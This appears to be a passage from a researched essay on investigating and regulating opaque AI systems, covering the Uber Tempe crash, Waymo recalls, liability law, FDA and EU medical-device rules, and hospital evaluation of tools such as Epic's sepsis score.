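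A decision to withdraw a system also needs a rule for bringing it back. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming the service on 25 June. The repair was evidently incomplete, because the same kind of mistake led to California's freeway ban in November.

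Waymo acted quickly after both groups of events, but its grounds for resuming were weaker. The recall report attributes the fault to cars giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, and a company that cannot tell which one it has should test the repair against both before it puts passengers back on the freeway.

### The crash in Tempe

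On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that investigators built from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
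|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

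The car had detected her in time. But whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected the danger but was programmed to wait one second before responding. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Under those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact. The car sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left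 and hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, leaving the operator as the main protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber rarely checked its recordings of operators. According to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

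Investigators could see each classification the software made, but not why it classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. They could find the most useful repair without knowing this, because a system that stored her earlier positions could have predicted her path even when it could not identify her. Uber changed its software to store the past positions of objects, and also let the car brake to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid. The company told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own estimate, and engineers could make it only because the car had stored its sensor data.

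Better monitoring might have exposed the danger earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. Most were minor, but one car had hit a post in a bicycle lane. Arizona authorities had not asked the companies testing there for safety data.

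### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on after stopping for school buses, while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The company described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved.

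Waymo's explanation is about as good as an engineer could hope for, because it links a specific change to a specific mistake. The company found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring, and its engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more common. It finished installing a repair on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and nobody was hit.

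*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had recorded 23 of these incidents on its bus cameras by late January, some of them after the recall. The case in which the remote worker answered "No" was one of the later ones. To a bystander, it would have looked the same as the earlier ones, but the company's repair could not have prevented it, because a person made the mistake. Only a record of the car's question and the worker's answer could show whether the mistake was the car's or the worker's.

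On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone seeing and reporting the event, so the absence of citations doesn't measure how often the cars make errors.

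Outsiders were important throughout. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that media reports prompted the agency's original investigation, and the school district's cameras supplied evidence independent of the company. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

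Waymo's chief safety officer replied that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had once committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. Comparing the two requires knowing how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo's cars committed about two dozen violations in roughly half a school year, when human drivers at the old rate would have committed about 5,000. Waymo's cars therefore had a lower violation rate only if they made up more than about 0.5% of the traffic meeting stopped buses. Human violations have since fallen, so the share needed is now higher.

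### What an end-to-end system would leave behind

In both investigations, engineers could trace the fault because the software produced intermediate results that people had named, such as "bicycle" or a prediction of a bus's movement. If a single network had turned Uber's camera images directly into steering and braking, its records would have contained only the images and the commands. Investigators would have known that the car failed to brake, but not that it had repeatedly lost track of the woman's path.

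With the stored sensor data and the exact version of the network, investigators could still have replayed the approach, removed the bicycle or moved the woman to a crosswalk, and checked whether the car braked. This would have been slower than reading a log, and someone would have had to think of the right change to test. The operator's phone use, the disabled Volvo braking system and Uber's lax supervision would have been just as easy to find, and they were among the easiest problems to fix.

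Few current end-to-end systems are that bare. Many keep internal maps, and Guan and colleagues note that some also have safety filters. An investigator should be cautious with the maps, because a network can display a cyclist on one while its planning stage makes little use of that information. Modular systems are also becoming harder to follow. Ullrich and colleagues point out that prediction and planning increasingly influence each other, so every part can pass its own check while the combination behaves badly. What a system records therefore matters more than whether its makers call it modular. Before approving a system, an authority should ask the company to reconstruct a past near miss from its records, regardless of which records the law requires it to keep.

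### Harm from medical AI

Investigators of medical errors usually have much less evidence than crash investigators. A crash happens at a known time and place, often in front of witnesses. If software wrongly clears a scan, the patient goes home, and a cancer found a year later looks like any other late diagnosis. The hospital may not have stored the software's score or version, and the doctor may not remember whether she looked at the output.

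In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals have to report certain device failures and injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database. But they can only report a problem if someone suspects the device caused it. The database also doesn't record how often people use each product, so nobody can use it to calculate an error rate, as they can for cars from crashes and miles driven.

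In 2021 the company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counts eight reports to the FDA in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the reports don't show whether the AI caused many of these events or none. The FDA had not confirmed the reports, the later period is longer, and surgeons may have used the device far more often.

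For each patient, a hospital can record the system's input and output, the software version and the clinician's decision. When a serious diagnosis is made late, staff can check what the system produced at the time. They should also check a sample of cases even if nobody has complained, because patients rarely know that software played a part in their care.

### Who answers for the error

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors did not charge Uber, which soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog (2019). They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but Uber had designed it, removed her colleague and disabled the automatic braking that might have made up for her inattention.

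A manufacturer can no longer assume that the supervising driver will take all the blame for a crash. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do, so the jury did not need to know why the network failed to stop the car.

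The plaintiffs needed data, and had to hire an expert to recover crash records that Tesla had said it could not find. Victims cannot rely on a federal investigation for this evidence, because American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in damages suits.

The company that operates a driverless car is the obvious party to hold responsible, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to its school bus fault. Under British law, victims do not have to prove what went wrong inside the software. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drove itself, but ministers do not expect the Act to be fully in force until 2027.

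The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, addresses the difficulty of proof more directly. It treats software as a product and allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company then has to prove otherwise. This gives developers of black-box systems a good reason to keep records, since being unable to explain a system's decision is no longer a useful defence.

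American medical law is less settled. A doctor who follows a wrong output faces the usual test for negligence, which is whether a reasonably competent doctor would have done the same. A hospital may be liable if it chose the system carelessly or ignored signs that it was failing. Patients have more trouble suing developers, partly because some courts have hesitated to treat software as a product. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha searched in 2024 for court decisions about physical injuries involving software and found only 51, most of which concerned ordinary software rather than modern AI.

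Holding a doctor responsible for an autonomous system's error is hard to defend, since she never saw the case. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous retinal screening system, accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Buyers of other autonomous systems should ask for similar terms. The developer is best placed to pay for errors within the use it approved, and the hospital for errors that result from using the system on patients outside that use or failing to monitor it. A clinician or supervising driver should answer for an error only if they had the information and the time to catch it.

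## How medical regulators decide

Medical regulators in the United States and Europe let companies sell AI systems whose individual outputs nobody can explain. They ask companies for a narrow statement of what the product is for, evidence that it does that job, and enough information for users to know its limits. London set similar conditions in his defence of black boxes, but he wanted trials that measured patients' health, and regulators often accept weaker evidence.

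### American routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Many Class I products, such as elastic bandages, go on sale without a review. For most Class II products, the company must show in a 510(k) notification that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route. The FDA then judges the product on its own evidence and writes rules for later products of the same type. Class III products need premarket approval, the strictest review, which usually involves clinical trials.

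According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k) review. This review compares a new device's intended use, technology and test performance with those of an earlier device. The comparison is awkward for trained networks because two networks with the same purpose and similar scores can rely on different cues, and one may have learned a shortcut. Clearance also doesn't mean that a device has improved patients' health in a trial.

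### IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised, through the De Novo route, a device called IDx-DR that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first device that could make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

The company made a narrow claim for IDx-DR, which was for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and which worked with one model of camera. The system reported whether the patient had "more than mild" disease. The clinic referred patients with a positive result to an eye specialist and retested those with a negative result in 12 months. The system gave no result when the photographs were too poor to judge.

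The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and its results covered 819 of them. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after about four hours of training, and the company had frozen the software beforehand. Specialist photographers also took wider images and a second kind of retinal scan, which an independent centre in Wisconsin graded to establish who had the disease. The trial therefore compared the software with a better examination than the one it was replacing, rather than with another opinion on the same photographs.

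| | Refer | Repeat in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people with more than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| 621 people without it | 65 | 556 |

This gives a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues published figures of 87.2% and 90.7% after adjusting for the extra high-risk patients the trial had deliberately recruited. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the team had set in advance. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target.

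About 73% of the referrals in the trial were correct. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, about 48% would be correct, and the system would miss about 13 people with the disease in every 1,000 it screened. These errors may be acceptable, because a needless referral leads to an eye examination and most people whose disease is missed will have another test a year later. Nobody measured whether the system helped patients keep more of their sight.

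The FDA also said the test should not be used on people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, people who had already had certain treatments for the retina, or pregnant women, in whom the disease can worsen quickly. Staff can check for these by asking patients or reading their records, so they can keep the system within the conditions of its trial without understanding how it reaches a result.

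IDx-DR was easier to inspect than a single network that produces a result directly from a photograph. It had separate detectors for signs that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combined their findings into a result, which was all the clinic received. Because the detectors were separate, an engineer could check whether the software had reported bleeding where there was none, much as investigators of the Uber crash could see how the car's software had classified a pedestrian. But the developers had trained the detectors on examples, so the engineer might not be able to say why one of them made a mistake.

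The decision on IDx-DR therefore doesn't prove that the FDA would have accepted a complete black box in 2018. The rules the FDA wrote for later products of this type are better evidence of its position. They require a full technical description of the algorithm, clinical results, training for users and tests of whether people can use the product correctly, but they don't require separate detectors or reasons for each output.

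### When opacity makes software a medical device

Some medical software needs no FDA review at all, and whether a clinician can see the basis for its advice helps to decide this. In 2016 Congress removed certain tools for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that does not bind anyone, interprets the four conditions that a tool has to meet:

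1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

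The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth condition by naming the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how the software was developed and tested. A doctor should be able to judge whether the patients in the training data resemble her own. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. The company does not have to reveal its network's weights, and it can describe its method in general terms as machine learning.

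One of the FDA's examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, that uses the written mammogram report and the rest of the patient's record to suggest what to do next. It does not analyse the image, and a doctor has time to consider its advice. The FDA still classes it as a device because the company has not told doctors enough about which information the tool uses, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. Deep Patient would probably also count as a device for the last of these reasons, since its predictions come from 500 unnamed values.

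Opaque software is therefore subject to review as a device, but its maker can still obtain clearance with evidence that it works. Some software is regulated no matter how clearly it explains its answers. Software that reads X-rays, for example, is a device under the first condition.

Urgency, like opacity, can lead the FDA to regulate software as a device. Software that warns staff of possible sepsis is a device, partly because nobody has time to review the basis for an alarm. The FDA expects more automation bias when decisions are urgent. It does not intend to enforce device rules on a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but it would if the tool predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

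The fourth condition has a serious weakness. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users understand the information, but it does not ask them to test whether the listed variables produced the recommendation. A company could attach SHAP scores to a black box and argue that doctors can now review the basis for its recommendations. If the FDA accepted this, a product with an untested explanation would avoid a review that a product with no explanation had to pass. A hospital that buys software that avoided review this way should run the faithfulness tests itself.

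The January 2026 guidance makes this more important. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a law firm's note on the first version of the guidance, explains that more products can now reach the market without premarket review. For example, the FDA now tolerates software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

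### What users should know, and how products may change

In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The regulators want companies to tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. This wording allows for devices that have no logic to report. The other information is useful even without the logic. For example, a doctor who knows that a system performed badly on patients with dense breast tissue can be careful with those patients even if neither she nor the developer knows the cause.

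This kind of information goes out of date when the developer retrains the model. Ordinary device rules require a new submission for a significant change, which discourages companies from correcting faults. To address this, the FDA can approve certain future changes together with the original product, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company lists the changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If an update passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without a new submission.

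Suppose a developer wants its retinal screening system to work with a second camera. The plan might require testing on photographs from 400 people with the disease and 2,000 without it, with a sensitivity of at least 85%. The developer may release the updated system only if it reaches that threshold. Updating the system to detect a different disease would normally require a new submission, because it would change what the product is for.

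Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first of these plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. The plans partly answer the objection that a model, unlike lithium, changes after its trial, but their value depends on the tests. A plan that required only better overall accuracy would have allowed the update to Transpara, the mammography software, without revealing that the update did not help with the cancers radiologists missed. The FDA should therefore ask for separate pass marks for the cases that matter most, and for fresh test cases, since a developer who repeatedly reuses the same ones may fit the model to them.

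### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

A retinal screening system has a few possible outputs, but users can ask a chatbot almost anything, and it can answer in almost any words. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The agency's web page for the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The agency invited comments under docket FDA-2026-N-7874 until 19 October.

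Few such devices, if any, had reached the market by then. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised one. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, counts one in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, which may explain the disagreement. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA gave two tools that draft chest X-ray reports a designation that is meant to speed up development and review but is not an approval.

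The FDA normally relies on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. But it wrote that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Many of these products also run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model from another company, and the device maker may know little about how that company trained it.

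The FDA suggests judging each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from providing information alone, such as a risk score, through information that directs someone to act and action under a clinician's supervision, to unsupervised action. The table uses examples that Innolitics takes from the paper.

| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
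|---|---|---|
| Directs someone to act | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a chatbot's advice less directive. The FDA would judge the chatbot on whole, realistic conversations, because a conversation that begins with general information may end with the chatbot telling a patient what to do. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as harm.

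Under this scheme, opacity is a reason to rate a function as riskier. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a measurement may carry significant risk, even without a recommendation, when users cannot independently judge whether it is correct. For the same reason, an output may be riskier when it goes to a patient instead of a doctor, or to a generalist instead of a specialist.

**Competency testing.** Nobody tests a newly qualified doctor on every case she might meet. She takes examinations, works under supervision and faces further checks during her career. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for devices, beginning with standard tests of the finished product, not of the foundation model alone. Innolitics lists ten things to test:

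- Three concern safety. The device should recognise emergencies, stay within its purpose even when a user tries to push it outside, and admit uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical skill, namely medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations such as drug doses, and communication.
- Two concern whether performance holds up across repeated runs, differently worded questions and different groups of people.
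- The last applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps themselves. They should notice when a tool fails and wait for a person's approval before doing anything irreversible.

None of the ten requires an explanation of how the model reached its answer. The comparison with doctors also has the same weakness as the one with learner drivers, because a language model may lack ordinary abilities that examiners assume people have. Rewording the questions would catch some failures that no one would expect from a doctor, such as changing a dose when the patient's symptoms are listed in a different order. It is less likely to catch failures that the test writers have not imagined. Public test questions may also have been in the model's training data, a problem the FDA acknowledges.

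**Clinical confirmation.** The company would then have to show that the product works in realistic use. Innolitics describes five methods, from least to most rigorous: testing the device on past cases, running it without using its output in care, having it talk to trained actors, having clinicians judge its answers to real cases, and conducting a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial. Actors are well suited to testing chatbots because they can withhold a symptom until the device asks about it, but these tests cannot show whether a real patient would follow the advice. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

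An open-ended answer often has no single correct version to compare it with. The benchmarks the FDA suggests include the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. According to Wilson Sonsini, the agency also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise receive, including a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. That comparison makes sense in a town without a dermatologist, but the same device could do harm in a city if people used it instead of seeing one, so approval on this basis should limit where the company may sell it.

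The most controversial idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitored it more closely after release. Companies could repeat the original tests on a schedule and after any change to the model, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could track changes in the device's performance or in the patients using it.

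Innolitics strongly supports exchanging early studies for monitoring after release. It argues that a study before release measures one version in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it works for these companies, but its argument about monitoring is sound and matches London's demand for continued checks.

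The first patients bear the risk. If a device makes no dangerous errors in 3,000 representative test conversations, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below about 0.1%. If the test has only 300 conversations, that limit rises to about 1%. With 20,000 patients a month, these limits would allow up to 20 dangerous errors in the first month after the larger test and up to 200 after the smaller one. Suppose the true rate is 1% and clinicians review 300 random conversations each month. They have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, but by the end of the month about 200 patients may have received dangerous advice. This trade-off is easier to defend if the company starts with a few hundred patients, or if a doctor checks the advice before anyone follows it. Clinicians reading the conversations may also miss an illness that the patient never mentioned.

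The FDA also raises the problem of a foundation model that changes without the device maker's agreement. It suggests that the model's developer could file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective. Filing would be voluntary, so it would help only if developers had a reason to disclose.

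### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported judging devices by both their independence and their consequences, but wanted the FDA to refine the scheme. It warned that rules that were too strict or too lenient could keep useful products from patients and discourage investment.

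Groups representing hospitals and doctors were more concerned with responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports their argument that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these tools because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is convincing for faults in the model, but less so for errors caused by a hospital using the tool outside its approved purpose.

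Covington points out that the FDA has not said which of the three device classes, or how much evidence, goes with each position on its two scales. Until it does, a company could choose pass marks that its product was sure to reach, then tell buyers that it had tested all ten abilities.

The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq. Covington thinks this could take months or years. Until then, the FDA has to judge each new product under its existing rules.

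### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already covers medical AI. It places software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in these classes before they are sold. The regulation also requires the manufacturer to supply a clinical evaluation, state the product's limits and keep collecting evidence once the product is in use, but it does not require an explanation of each output.

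The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 13 requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer here is usually the hospital. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and any changes the provider planned in advance. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

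Lawyers can read this in two ways. A strict reading is that interpreting an output requires knowing the reasons for it, so a black box would break the law. On a looser reading, a radiologist can interpret a score of 8 out of 10 if she knows how often patients with that score turn out to have cancer. The looser reading fits the text better, because the words "where applicable" would make little sense if every system had to provide explanations. No court has settled the question, since the duties do not yet apply, and a patient's own right to an explanation is a separate matter.

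Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against over-relying on its output, and override or stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomously the system acts. For medical devices, the Act does not require a person to approve every output, so an autonomous retinal screening system could probably comply if trained staff monitored its results and could take it out of service. Hospitals would have to give those staff enough time and authority to oversee it effectively.

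Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Devices already on sale by the relevant date will generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. A hospital that signs a long contract now should therefore use it to require the information and oversight the hospital needs.

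The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. Great Britain's device rules, which derive from older European law, let manufacturers themselves certify some diagnostic software that would need assessment by a notified body in the EU. The MHRA has said it intends to put more of this software into higher risk classes. For now, a British hospital should ask whether anyone outside the manufacturer has examined the evidence.

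## What clinicians, hospitals and patients accept

Federal regulators never review most medical AI, according to the law professor Glenn Cohen in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of the devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025 were supported by a randomised trial. A hospital therefore has to find out for itself whether a system works on its patients.

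### Testing a tool before staff rely on it

A careful hospital tests the tool on stored records of its own patients, then runs it on new patients without showing staff the alerts. It needs to know how many cases the tool catches at the score that will trigger an alert, how many alerts a nurse will get in a shift, and whether the tool does worse on some wards or for some groups. It also has to check when the alerts arrive, because an alert that comes after a doctor has ordered treatment counts as a correct prediction but doesn't help the patient.

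A committee usually makes the decision. It should include a doctor and a nurse from the ward that will use the tool, someone who can analyse the test data, and the people responsible for data security and legal risk. An expert interviewed in *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI), wants the same committee to oversee a tool from purchase to retirement, with compulsory local testing and a way for staff to report harm.

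Many hospitals do less than this. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of the American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. Cohen blames the cost, which some hospitals cannot afford. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued recommendations for using AI, but these leave most of the work to each hospital. Small hospitals could share the cost by testing a tool together, as long as each one sees its own results.

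A hospital has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract. It can ask which facts about the patient the tool uses, whose records it was trained on, and how it performed at hospitals that had no part in building it. The contract can require notice of every update, access to the tool's logs, and permission to publish the hospital's own test results. If the vendor refuses permission to publish, other hospitals would have to repeat the same test without knowing the earlier results.

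Since 2025 a federal rule has required vendors of certified record systems to show users basic facts about the predictive tools they supply, such as each tool's inputs and how the vendor tested it. Users see these facts inside their own system, which is little help to a hospital still choosing a tool. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* says that dozens of sepsis models are on the market and hospitals cannot compare even which predictors they use. The US health department has proposed dropping the federal requirement. If it does, hospitals will have to require the same information in their contracts with vendors.

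### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment makes survival more likely. Epic, a large American vendor of electronic medical records, supplied a score that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the score before Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation in 2021.

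Epic's score had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 2,552 stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| 35,903 stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The score missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was right. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors were already treating many of the patients the score identified, so it picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

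Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the score. That may be true, but the need for tuning is also a good reason for a hospital not to rely on the vendor's figures.

A 2024 study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, helps to explain the poor result. They found an AUC of 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the formal definition of sepsis. When they left out predictions made after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The score apparently reflected the doctors' own suspicions. UC San Diego makes the same point about antibiotics, since a doctor who has prescribed them is already worried about infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside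 tests of this first version, so two hospitals could have had very different results with the same product.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this first version as a penalised regression with fixed weights, which is a kind of scoring chart. Unlike a deep network, it used arithmetic that a person could have followed, but Epic kept the model proprietary. In November 2022 Epic released a second version that combines many decision trees and learns from each hospital's own records, so it is harder to follow.

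The new version also seems to work better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These figures can't be directly compared with Michigan's, because researchers define sepsis differently and some judge a whole stay by its highest score, which may come late. The new version still produced many alerts, most of them false, and its performance varied considerably between hospitals. Because it is trained locally, each hospital also has, in effect, a different model.

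The episode also affected regulation. The FDA finalised its guidance on decision support in 2022, after scrutiny of Epic's score, according to MedTech Dive. That guidance treated more software as medical devices, and the agency relaxed parts of it in 2026.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals build their own models, so they know where the data come from and can correct faults without waiting for a vendor. UC San Diego's hospitals, for example, use a deep-learning sepsis model called COMPOSER, which makes no prediction when a patient is too unlike those it was trained on. In 2024 Aaron Boussina and colleagues reported that the death rate among sepsis patients in two emergency departments was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected after COMPOSER was introduced. This is better evidence than most commercial products have, because it concerns patients' survival. But the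 study compared periods before and after the launch, so other improvements in care could explain some of the difference.

A hospital that builds a model also has an interest in finding that it works. Hospitals rarely submit such models to the FDA, and the agency's authority over software used only inside the hospital that built it is unsettled. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

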